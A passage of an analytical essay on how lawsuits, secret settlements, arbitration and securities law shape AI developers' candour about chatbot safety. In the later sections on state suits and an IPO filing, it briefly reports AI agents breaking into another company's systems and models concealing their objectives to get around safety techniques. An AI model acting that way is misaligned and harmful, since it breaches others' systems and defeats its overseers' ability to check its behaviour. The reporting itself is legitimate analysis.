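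The firm can lose more in the second period, when it knows how dangerous its product is and its customers do not. A firm would like to charge more whether its product is safe or dangerous, but in the model customers protect themselves by buying less often when the price is high. Lost sales hurt a firm with better technology less, because it can earn more by using that technology for something else. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a plant that can make either medicines or vitamins. Customers can therefore trust a high price as a sign of safety, but the safest products sell the fewest units. So the average safety of what people buy is lower than it would be under openness, even if secrecy stops nobody from proving a claim. It may also fall from the first period to the second.

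If the other use earns too little, customers can't infer from a high price that a product is safe. Safe and dangerous products then sell at the same price, which reflects the average safety of the products that firms keep. A firm with a dangerous product can charge more than informed customers would pay, so it keeps technology that is even less safe.

### When a firm would choose openness

A firm that settles openly pays more claims but avoids losing sales to customers who are wary of secrecy. If secrecy would save a developer $8m and cost it $12m in lost sales, openness would gain it $4m, provided customers believed its promise. They might not, since the developer could still settle a bad case secretly. Daughety and Reinganum therefore assume that a firm must pay an independent auditor to check. The developer would choose openness if the audit cost $3m, but secrecy if it cost $5m. In the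 second case it would still support a legal ban on secrecy, which would give it the same credibility at no cost. If secrecy saved it $15m instead of $8m, it would oppose the ban.

Companies have occasionally paid for this kind of proof. General Electric hired an accounting firm to check its contracts for large turbines, so buyers could be sure it gave no secret discounts. But Daughety and Reinganum noted in 2005 that few firms, if any, had committed to open settlements. They thought customers were only beginning to notice how common secret settlements were.

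Changes in liability can make a firm more open or more secretive. A cap on damages leaves customers with more of the loss, so they are warier of a secretive firm and the firm has more reason to be open. Liability to bystanders can have the opposite effect, because customers worry less about secrecy when they expect bystanders' lawsuits to keep the firm careful.

### How well the model fits AI

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The model assumes strict liability, so the firm owes compensation for every injury that a customer can prove it caused. In chatbot suits, the plaintiff may also have to prove carelessness. The documents that a settlement hides often bear on whether the developer was careless, so secrecy probably defeats more claims in AI cases than it would under strict liability.

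The model also assumes that customers pay a price that reflects the risk. Most chatbot users pay nothing, so they can respond to risk only by using the product less, and few could estimate the chance of harm. A developer's choice may therefore be closer to the calculation with 30 and 50 injuries than to the one with 14 and 15.

On the other hand, AI developers can fix a product more cheaply than firms in the model can, and they can test it before anyone is hurt. If a fix cost $8.4m instead of $84m, an open developer that counted only its own payments would make it if it prevented more than three injuries, and a secretive one if it prevented more than five. Customers in the model can also see when the firm replaces its technology, whereas AI developers often change their systems without announcing it.

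Real developers have rivals, but competition does not necessarily make openness more profitable. Daughety and Reinganum (2004), in *Competition and Confidentiality*, studied two firms that each know only the safety of their own product. Both raise their prices to signal that their products are safe, which weakens the competition between them. If customers have strong enough preferences between the products for reasons other than safety, both firms earn more than they would if everyone knew how safe the products were. Average quality falls because customers shift towards the lower-quality firm. Two chatbot companies with loyal users might both prefer that nobody could compare their safety records.

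### Does secrecy signal guilt?

Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, found that whether a defendant pays for secrecy is a poor guide to how guilty it is. In their model, two people injured by the same defendant may sue one after the other. The defendant knows how likely it is to lose, but the plaintiffs do not. The second victim may need a clue from the first case to realise who injured her.

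Their formula can be applied to the award and trial costs in the running example. Suppose the plaintiffs think the developer's chance of losing could be anything from 20% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that a trial would certainly alert the second victim, an open settlement would alert her 80% of the time, and a secret one 40% of the time.

| | Open settlement | Secret settlement |
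|---|---|---|
| First plaintiff's demand | $9.8m | $11.8m |
| Developers that accept | Those with at least a 61% chance of losing | Those with at least a 54% chance of losing |
| Average chance of losing among those that accept | 81% | 77% |
| Share of first suits that settle | 48% | 58% |
| Expected trials across both suits | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first plaintiff charges $2m more for a secret settlement, but more developers accept, because even a moderately guilty developer will pay to avoid a second suit. The guiltiest developers are therefore hard to distinguish from the others. Settling is still a sign of guilt, since developers that settle have a higher chance of losing than the 60% average for all developers, but keeping the settlement secret is not a further sign. The secrecy of the settlements that Character.AI, Google and Tesla have reached is therefore weak evidence of how damaging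 their files are.

In this model, secrecy benefits both the defendant and the first plaintiff. The second plaintiff loses more than the first gains, so the average plaintiff is worse off. The model assumes that the defendant knows its chance of losing, which is doubtful for chatbot companies while no court has ruled on the main legal questions.

A developer may also settle early to stop victims from joining forces. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) describes a model in which victims who sue together share costs and have stronger cases. The defendant therefore has a reason to settle with the first victim to sue before others can join her. Victims who expect this all sue at once, in what the paper calls a "gold rush". If all the victims know what hurt them, the defendant may then prefer that the law prohibit such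 early settlements. If most do not know, the defendant prefers to settle in secret. Secrecy could suppress more claims about dependence on chatbots than about teenagers' deaths, because parents who have read about other deaths are more likely to suspect a chatbot than an adult who has slowly become dependent on one.

### The defence of secrecy

Plaintiffs may want confidentiality too. Gloria Allred, a lawyer who has represented many victims of sexual harassment, argues that they often do not want relatives, colleagues or future employers to know what happened. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) reviews her argument along with many others in a debate that goes back to the 1980s. Parents might also want to keep private the messages their child sent to a chatbot. Secrecy can also protect trade secrets and, in AI cases, the exact wording that gets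 past a safeguard, which other users could copy.

Business groups add that companies would settle less often without secrecy, and that published settlements attract weak copycat claims. The law professor Richard Epstein predicted a "litigation explosion". The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* opposed a federal bill against secrecy, arguing that it would expose private information, slow complex cases and leave some injured people with worse settlements.

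The economic models partly support the defenders of secrecy. In the example with two victims, secrecy led to more early settlements and fewer trials. In the product safety model, secrecy saves legal costs, so it can leave the firm and its customers at least as well off if customers know the risk and nobody else gets hurt. That defence fails when bystanders bear uncompensated losses, and it is weak when users do not know the risk.

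Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, argues that both sides of the debate are too sure how a ban on confidential settlements would affect how often cases settle. No ban could effectively cover agreements reached before a lawsuit. A company that wanted silence would therefore hurry to settle before the plaintiff filed, which would save more legal costs than settling later. Published settlements would also show plaintiffs and defendants what similar claims are worth. In the running example, the parties can settle only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by no more than 30 percentage points. If knowledge of earlier settlements cut the gap from 35 points to 25, a case that would have gone to trial would settle. That knowledge would also discourage people with hopeless claims.

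A ban on confidential settlements might also affect large and small cases differently, depending on whether a company fears publicity about one big settlement more than about several small ones. In *Illuminating Secrecy*, Moss concludes that economics cannot predict the net effect and so gives no reason to reject a ban. His point about early settlement is less reassuring for product safety, because if a developer settled with a family before they filed a complaint, other users might never learn about the incident.

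### How common are secret settlements?

The best-known count covers only settlements sealed by a judge, which are a small part of the subject. Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues (2004), in *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, searched 288,846 federal civil cases and found 1,270, or one in 227, in which a judge had apparently sealed a settlement agreement. Personal injury suits made up 30% of the sealed cases, according to *Sealed Settlements Relatively Rare in Federal Court* (2004). The complaint stayed open to the public in 97% of them. According to Reagan's *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements*, the settlement amount was typically the only part of the court record that the sealing kept secret.

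This count doesn't prove that secret settlements are rare, as opponents of reform have claimed. A judge can seal only what the parties file, and they hardly ever file a settlement. They sign a private contract that includes a promise of silence and send the court a short notice of dismissal. Reagan and colleagues themselves described confidential agreements as common. One federal magistrate judge estimated that 85% to 90% of settlements in employment discrimination cases were confidential, according to Engstrom and colleagues. No one has a reliable figure for product injury cases.

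Judges also readily seal other documents. Nora Freeman Engstrom and co-authors studied more than 2 million federal civil cases and found that judges granted at least 90% of requests to seal (ELS Blog, *Court-Sealed Documents*, 2026). Most of the judges did not cite the legal standard for sealing, which is supposed to be strict. About 10% of the cases that reached summary judgment contained at least one sealed document.

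Secrecy has played a part in several well-known product scandals. Engstrom and colleagues list asbestos, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, Firestone tyres and General Motors ignition switches, among others. The Incidental Economist's *Confidentiality in Drug and Medical Device Litigation* gives the example of Wyeth, a drug company that patients sued from 2002 over its hormone treatments. In 2009 a court released documents from the suits at the request of a medical journal and the New York Times. The documents showed that Wyeth had paid for favourable articles about its products, which academics then published under their own names.

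The law professor Arthur Miller argued in 1991 that claims of hidden hazards did not withstand scrutiny. Engstrom and colleagues think later cases have refuted him. These cases show that secrecy can delay a warning, but not how often it does, because they include only dangers that eventually became public.

### What happened when California restricted secrecy

The strongest study of a ban on settlement secrecy covers harassment cases. Since January 2019, California's STAND Act has voided any settlement term that hides the facts of a filed claim of sexual harassment, sexual assault or workplace sex discrimination. The parties may still keep the amount secret, and the victim may ask to hide her identity. Engstrom and colleagues examined more than 250,000 Los Angeles court cases and compared cases under the act with two groups of employment cases that it did not cover.

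| Measure, one year after the act | Compared with other discrimination and harassment cases | Compared with other employment cases |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per month | Down 8% | Down 12% |
| Cases lasting 18 months or more | Up 1% | Up 14% |
| Filings and orders per case | Down 4% | Down 4% |

Settlement evidently did not collapse. Only two of the six changes were statistically significant: the 12% fall in new cases and the 14% rise in long cases. The figures for length and activity are less certain than those for new cases, because the differences between the groups were already changing in the year before the act, and the pandemic then disrupted the courts.

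The researchers had no data on how much victims received, so they interviewed lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer, 14 said the act had not reduced settlements, and the other thought it had in perhaps a tenth of cases. Several lawyers also said victims benefited from being free to talk about what had happened to them.

These results probably understate how much a ban would affect settlements over a dangerous product. An employer paying for a victim's silence may have only a handful of victims, whereas a developer with millions of users may be paying to prevent hundreds of claims, so a ban should reduce the first plaintiff's settlement more. In both settings, however, a public complaint reveals much of what the plaintiff alleges, so a company gains less from silence after the suit begins, which may be why the STAND Act changed so little.

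Evidence from other states is weak. Blair Bullock and Joni Hersch found that a New Mexico law against secrecy in workplace cases increased the number of claims and reduced the settlement rate. Engstrom and colleagues object that New Mexico is so small that one of the datasets may have included only about one relevant case a month. Two early papers found no fall in settlements after Florida's 1990 law, but they examined only trends in Florida, without a proper comparison group. None of these studies measured whether products or workplaces became safer.

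### Laws against secrecy and ways around them

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act is the broadest of the older laws. Since 1990 it has voided any part of an agreement with the "purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard". A public hazard includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again, which could well describe a chatbot. The act might therefore apply to Garcia's settlement with Character.AI and Google, if Florida law governs the agreement.

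When a Florida Senate committee reviewed the act two decades later, it found that parties did not often invoke it, and rarely against private settlements. This is probably because outsiders cannot challenge an agreement they have never heard of, and the plaintiff who signed it has already taken the money. Even if the confidentiality clause is void, it can scare the plaintiff out of speaking. Engstrom and colleagues cite one agreement that set damages of $750,000 for each breach of confidentiality, and few people would risk that on their own reading of a statute.

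In 2002, the federal judges in South Carolina adopted a rule against sealing any settlement filed with the court. Parties avoid it by not filing their settlements. A wider Texas rule, dating from 1990, presumes that the public may see even unfiled settlements if they bear on public health or safety. Versions of a Sunshine in Litigation Act have failed repeatedly in Congress since the 1990s. The 2011 bill would have stopped federal courts from enforcing settlement terms that hide information about public health or safety, but the full Senate never voted on it.

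The newer laws, which followed the MeToo movement, mostly concern harassment and discrimination, so they would not cover the suits over deaths in San Francisco. They also show how easily parties can escape such rules:

- They can settle before anyone files a claim, which puts the agreement outside California's act.
- They can write into the contract that another state's law applies. Engstrom and colleagues think that this does not work, but some lawyers try it.
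- In New York, the company can insist on secrecy as a condition of paying, and the victim then declares that secrecy is her preference, which the law allows.

In 2017 Congress tried to discourage secrecy through the tax system by barring companies from deducting sexual harassment settlements that require it. At the 21% federal corporate rate, losing the deduction on a $5.5m settlement costs a company about $1.2m. Critics expect companies to keep the deduction by stating that none of the money is for harassment.

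Saul Levmore and Frank Fagan argue in *Semi-Confidential Settlement in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault* that, in some settings, the parties should have to reveal the substance of a settlement but not the sum. This would suit defendants who mainly fear that a published figure will become the minimum for the next claimant. One company lawyer told Engstrom and colleagues that this fear was the main reason for confidentiality clauses. The compromise would cost a developer more if its main aim were to hide evidence. In the chatbot example, all of the $22m comes from keeping four people from proving their claims, and they need the first plaintiff's documents regardless of what she was paid.

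### Arbitration

A company can get much the same secrecy without paying for it if its customers have agreed to private arbitration. An arbitrator paid by the parties decides the dispute instead of a judge. There is no public complaint, reporters cannot attend the hearing, and the decision usually stays private. For several years, OpenAI's terms of use have required American consumers to arbitrate unless they opt out within 30 days of signing up.

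Arbitration can hide more than a secret settlement does. In almost all the federal cases with sealed settlements, anyone could still read the complaint, including the plaintiff's account of the danger. Arbitration leaves no such public file, so although a user is often free to talk about her case, the next user's lawyer cannot look it up. The arbitrator's decision also does not bind anyone else. Each claimant may have to find the same evidence again, so fewer can prove their claims, just as under secret settlement. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data on consumer cases, such as the business's name, the type of dispute and the result, but the data do not include the evidence.

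States can do little about this, because the Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that disfavour arbitration. Congress can make exceptions, and since 2022 people who allege sexual harassment or assault have been able to refuse arbitration even if they had agreed to it in advance. The AI LEAD Act's limits on contract terms might do something similar for people injured by AI products.

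Arbitration clauses do not bind everyone. The victims of a user's violence never agreed to the terms. Children can usually cancel their contracts, and in California a clause that the dead person accepted generally does not bind relatives who sue over the death. This is probably one reason the best-known chatbot suits are in open court. The clauses mostly affect adults who survive, such as those who followed bad medical advice or lost their savings to a faulty AI agent.

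## Does the threat of lawsuits make public safety claims more accurate?

The threat of a lawsuit can change what a developer tells the public before anyone is injured. The developer might make a safety claim more accurate, either by correcting the wording or by improving the product to match it. It might instead make the claim too vague to be proved false, or make no claim at all.

Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot always gives a crisis line number when a user mentions suicide, but in the developer's own tests it does so 88% of the time. The developer could stop making a false claim by fixing the chatbot, publishing the 88% figure, saying instead that it "takes user safety seriously", or deleting the sentence. Only the first two would help a parent decide whether a child should use the chatbot.

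### When is a safety claim more than sales talk?

American courts dismiss lawsuits over "puffery", or sales talk that a reasonable customer would not take as a checkable fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the advertisements affected what customers bought.

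| What a developer might say | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Sales talk |
| "Our safest model yet" | Open to argument, but closer to a fact if the developer has test results for each model |
| "Suitable for ages 13 and over" | A claim of fact, especially if the developer's own research contradicts it |
| "Passed all our suicide-prevention tests" | A claim of fact |

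A product's name can also mislead, as a California ruling on Tesla's "Autopilot" held. A true statement can mislead too if it leaves out something important. For example, a developer that announced nine passed safety tests but did not disclose a failed tenth would be telling a half-truth.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a false statement or a half-truth, but not over a pure omission. An injured user can sue over an omission, because product liability covers failure to warn. Investor suits therefore give a company some reason to say less, while injury suits give it a reason to warn people.

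### The 1995 Act and its protection for forecasts

Nobody has measured how lawsuits affect AI safety claims. Researchers know much more about their effect on earnings forecasts, because companies publish thousands of forecasts and anyone can check them against actual earnings within months.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave these researchers a change in the law to study. It introduced a stricter pleading standard and a pause on discovery, and it required judges to check at the end of each case whether either side had made baseless arguments. If a complaint was seriously baseless, the normal penalty is paying the defendant's legal fees.

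The Act also created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as a forecast of next year's profit. A company is not liable for a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Many managers were withholding forecasts for fear of being sued if the forecasts turned out to be wrong, and Congress wanted them to publish more.

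The safe harbor does not cover statements about the present, and most safety claims are of that kind. For example, "Our model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons" is a claim about current fact, while "We expect our next model to refuse 99% of requests for help with weapons" is a forecast.

### What companies did when the risk changed

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Act, more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of a suit. Forecast accuracy did not change significantly.

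An earlier version of the study used 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Stanford Business School (1998) reported that the extra forecasts were mainly good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. Forecasts also became more detailed, for example by giving narrower ranges. They did not become more optimistic, although critics had feared that the Act would allow rosy predictions.

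The Act applied to all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded after the first year that companies were reluctant to publish many more forecasts. The finding that high-risk companies changed most is good evidence that the Act mattered, but the strong stock market of the mid-1990s may also have made managers more willing to publish forecasts.

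The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a cleaner comparison by Joel Houston and three co-authors. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states read the Act's pleading rule more strictly than other courts did. Class actions by investors then fell by 50% more in those states than elsewhere. Houston's team matched 467 companies there with 467 similar companies in other states and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after.

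The western companies responded to the lower risk by forecasting less. Before the ruling, both groups issued about the same number of forecasts. Three years later, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The western companies also became about 6% less likely to issue any forecast. The pattern reversed when the Supreme Court set a uniform standard in 2007, which made suits in the west easier again. Companies in Nevada also forecast less after the state weakened its own liability rules in 2001. These results concern the number of forecasts, not their accuracy.

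*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion by studying another kind of suit, the derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before suing themselves. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members are often defendants, so the laws should have made these suits harder to bring.

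After a state passed such a law, companies incorporated there issued earnings forecasts about 12% more often than companies in states without one. They also made about 8% more voluntary filings with the SEC, and the section of the annual report where managers explain results grew by about 7%. Companies disclosed more good news and more bad news. More forecasts proved too high and more proved too low, but forecasts also became more precise. The increase was concentrated among companies that had faced a high risk of derivative suits.

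The increase in forecasts is the least reliable of the main results, because the laws may not have reduced lawsuits. Bourveau and his co-authors relied on earlier work that found a one-third drop in derivative suits. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, describes a study in which she and three colleagues examined suits from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant effect on their number. Some measures of disclosure did change, but the results disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and several measures had started moving before the laws passed. Bourveau's team found no early changes in its own data in the year before a law. But if the laws did not make suits rarer, the extra forecasts are not evidence of what happens when the risk of a suit falls.

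*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examines the defendants in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, these companies were less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. The forecasts they did issue covered shorter periods, included fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. Investors were also more surprised when earnings came out. The accuracy of the forecasts was not detectably different from what it had been before the period covered by the suit.

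| Study | Change in the risk of a suit | Forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Fell in 1995, with special protection for forecasts | More, and more detailed | Forecast errors unchanged |
| Houston and colleagues | Fell in nine western states in 1999 | Fewer (2.5 a year against 3.5) | Not measured |
| Bourveau and colleagues | Expected to fall in 23 states, but perhaps did not | About 12% more | More precise |
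| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors had already sued | Fewer and vaguer | Forecast errors unchanged |

### Why the results conflict

Robinson, Skinner and Wang explain that managers fear two kinds of suit. Investors may sue over a forecast that proved wrong, which gives managers a reason to say less, or over bad news the company held back, which gives them a reason to say more and say it sooner. Both fears affect what companies publish, and either can be stronger.

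This explains most of the disagreement. The 1995 Act specifically protected forecasts, so companies could publish them with less fear, while hiding bad news remained risky. The western ruling made all investor class actions harder, including those over hidden bad news, so companies there had less reason to warn investors early. A company that has just been sued has seen lawyers quote its own statements against it, and may well conclude that making them was a mistake.

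Investors usually sue after a share price has collapsed, so the sued companies may instead have forecast less because their business had become harder to predict. Rogers and Van Buskirk found no loss of forecasting ability and allowed for changes of chief executive, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. A published comment, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepted the drop in disclosure as robust but questioned what it meant.

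The two studies that measured errors found that legal risk changed how much companies said, and how precisely, but not how accurate they were. These findings may apply only partly to AI. An honest manager can still get a forecast wrong, because nobody knows next year's profit. A developer usually knows its test results when it makes a safety claim, so it has much more control over whether the claim is accurate. Investors also find out within months whether an earnings forecast was right, with or without a lawsuit, whereas a false claim about a chatbot's test results may never come to light unless someone sues.

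### Candour after an injury

Medicine provides a more direct test of what happens when an organisation admits a mistake. Some American hospitals run disclosure-and-offer programmes, in which they tell patients about errors, investigate them and offer compensation if the care was poor. The best-known result is a fall in lawsuits at the University of Michigan's hospitals, but there was no comparison group.

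Later studies partly fill that gap. A 2018 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that did not. It found that trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, and that liability worsened at none. A 2016 study of the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, by Bruce Lambert and colleagues, found that staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports after the programme began, while claims halved. The reports matter here because a hospital cannot tell patients about errors that its staff never record.

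Apology laws do much less. Most American states have one, which typically stops a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Many cover only expressions of sympathy, so "I'm sorry you're in pain" is protected but "I'm sorry I cut the wrong nerve" is not. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found in 2011 that cases settled faster after states passed these laws, and that payments for the most severe injuries fell. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi disagreed in 2019, using an insurer's records that included claims that never became lawsuits. The insurer covered most American doctors in one specialty. They found that apology laws made no substantial difference for doctors who performed surgery, while other doctors became more likely to be sued and the average payment rose.

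McMichael and his co-authors suggest that an apology can tell a patient about an error she would otherwise have missed. The law keeps the apology out of court, but she can look for other evidence. That fits the difference between surgeons and other doctors, since patients more often notice surgical mistakes for themselves. The newer study had better data, so apology laws probably do not reduce lawsuits. Disclosure programmes seem to work better because they also offer money and an explanation.

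Many AI injuries are more like the medical mistakes that patients do not notice. Suppose a chatbot update gives 20 users dangerously wrong advice about medicines, and only four of them work out why they fell ill. If the developer says nothing, those four sue, and each suit costs it $300,000 including legal fees, or $1.2m in total. If it contacts all 20 and pays each of them $200,000 straight away, it spends $4m. Telling everyone would be cheaper only if at least 14 of the 20 would have sued anyway. A hospital that knows most of its injured patients will complain has a much stronger financial reason to be open.

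### The states' case against OpenAI

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 are testing when a general claim of safety becomes a false statement of fact. According to Bernard and Hendrix's review of the complaints, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed Meta's $18bn settlement over children's safety.

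Some of the alleged claims are much easier to check than others:

- OpenAI gave its app an age rating of 12 or 13 and over, which the states can compare with how the chatbot behaved with users of that age.
- It pledged a larger share of its computing power to safety research and, according to the states, did not follow through. A broken promise is not usually a false statement unless the company never meant to keep it.
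- It described ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable, which it can defend as sales talk.

The states argue that these statements, together with the company's former non-profit status, created a false appearance of safety. That argument may help them, because consumer protection law generally considers the overall impression a seller creates, not only individual statements. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it gave "dangerous medical advice", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers.

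Penalties could be large, and no user has to prove an injury. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 for each violation. If a court counted every Iowan who saw a false claim as a separate violation, a claim seen by 1,000 Iowans could lead to a $40m penalty. Judges have a lot of discretion and rarely go that far.

The states also cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to argue that the agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A developer could respond to these complaints by no longer describing its products as safe, or by no longer publishing reports about what went wrong.

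### Warnings as evidence

The suit that advocacy groups filed on 12 November relies much more heavily on AI companies' candour about risk. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on behalf of four nonprofits, which want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The Associated Press reported that the complaint cites documented cyberattacks and the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could one day destroy humanity.

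The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation meets the law's requirement of lost money or property if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it challenges. No court has ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

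In this case even true warnings from executives can hurt the companies, because a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. The warnings help to show that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. Denying the risk could also help plaintiffs, because the denial may be a false statement, so the cautious course is to say nothing.

There are two reasons to think this effect will be modest. First, the nonprofits sued Meta as well as Anthropic, even though Meta's leaders have warned about catastrophe far less. Second, if a judge did order a halt, it would probably be because of what the systems can do, which the nonprofits can prove from published tests and incidents.

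Such warnings give a developer little protection in injury suits, because a warning helps the defense only if it covers the danger that hurt the user. A speech about human extinction, for example, does not warn parents that a chatbot may encourage a teenager's delusions.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its filing to sell shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

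Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists several more specific admissions. The company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, and their misbehaviour could undermine that work. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

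These admissions are more candid than most advertising, partly because of securities law. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing contained a false statement on an important matter or left out a fact that it had to include. They do not have to prove that the company knew about the error. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover a company's first public offering, so it does not protect Anthropic's forecasts in the filing. Leaving out risks is also legally dangerous, because SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of investing. Section 11 also lets a judge make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees if the losing side's case had no merit.

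The law becomes more lenient once a company's shares are trading. Investors who sue over its later reports normally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly, and the safe harbor covers its forecasts. A developer's public claims may therefore face their strictest legal test in the months around its first share sale.

The same rules also encourage long disclosures. Investors cannot later accuse a company of hiding a risk it disclosed, so lawyers add every risk they can think of, and nothing forces the company to say how likely each one is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor learns more from an estimate like that than from pages of things that "could" happen.

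Critics have complained about what those pages leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to anyone but investors. That second complaint is about the law, which requires a company to describe harms to the public only if they could also hurt its shareholders.

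Courts do act against one kind of vagueness, presenting a risk as hypothetical when the event has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this can mislead investors and revived a suit against Alphabet, which had warned that privacy failures could happen when it had already discovered one. After that ruling, a developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems would be unwise to tell investors only that this might happen. Anthropic states in its filing that criminals have already used AI in major cyberattacks.

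SpaceX has tried to avoid such suits. The terms of its share offering bar class actions and send investors' disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect a court challenge and warn that the company could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. If the terms survive, few small investors will find it worthwhile to sue over a false statement. The evidence from the western states suggests that companies facing little threat of a lawsuit would publish less.

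### How procedure changes the choice

Rules on fees, settlement offers and discovery change how much each response costs a developer. Suppose a developer expects ten suits like the running example, each for $10m, and its tests show that its chatbot sometimes fails users in crisis. If it publishes an accurate warning, each plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning. If it makes a false claim, says something vague or says nothing, each has a 35% chance, which rises to 60% if the plaintiffs obtain the test results.

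| Rule | Cost per suit with an accurate warning | Cost per suit without one, tests stay hidden | Cost per suit without one, tests come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | $4m | $5.5m | $8m |
| Florida-type offer rule, plaintiff has made an offer | $4.16m | $5.78m | $8.48m |
| One-way fee award | $4.2m | $5.85m | $8.6m |
| Loser-pays rule | $2.6m | $4.55m | $7.8m |

Under the American rule, the warning saves the developer $1.5m per suit if the tests would have stayed hidden and $4m if discovery would have revealed them. Discovery therefore affects the saving much more than the fee rule, which adds at most 30% in either case.

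An honest warning also reduces sales. If the developer would lose $20m in subscriptions, it gains from warning people under the American rule only if it thinks the tests have at least a 20% chance of being revealed. The threshold drops to 14% under the offer rule, 13% with a one-way award and 2% under loser-pays. But if loser-pays deterred three of the ten families from suing, the threshold under that rule would rise to 28%, and the developer would have less reason to be honest than under the American rule.

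Anything that ends suits early makes an honest warning less attractive. Suppose the developer publishes the warning because it thinks there is a 24% chance that its test results will come out. If formal offers then let it end more suits before discovery, cutting that chance to 12%, a vague statement becomes cheaper than the warning, even under the offer rule. A pause on discovery like the one in the 1995 Act would have a similar effect. To get past a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff would need to know what the tests showed before she could request the results, which is rarely possible unless an employee has spoken out.

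In these figures, a developer faces the same risk from injured users whether it makes a false claim, a vague claim or none, because they can sue over a failure to warn in each case. A false claim adds the risk that the state will sue even if nobody was injured. A developer can avoid most of that added risk by deleting the claim or making it vaguer. Suits by states therefore do more to stop false claims than to produce accurate ones, and the pressure to publish a warning comes mainly from injured users who can obtain the developer's files.

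Under the American rule, the threat of lawsuits puts hardly any pressure on developers to make accurate claims when each user's loss is small. A developer could falsely advertise its chatbot's tax advice as 99% accurate without much fear of being sued by the users it misleads, unless a one-way fee award and a minimum sum per violation made their suits worth filing.

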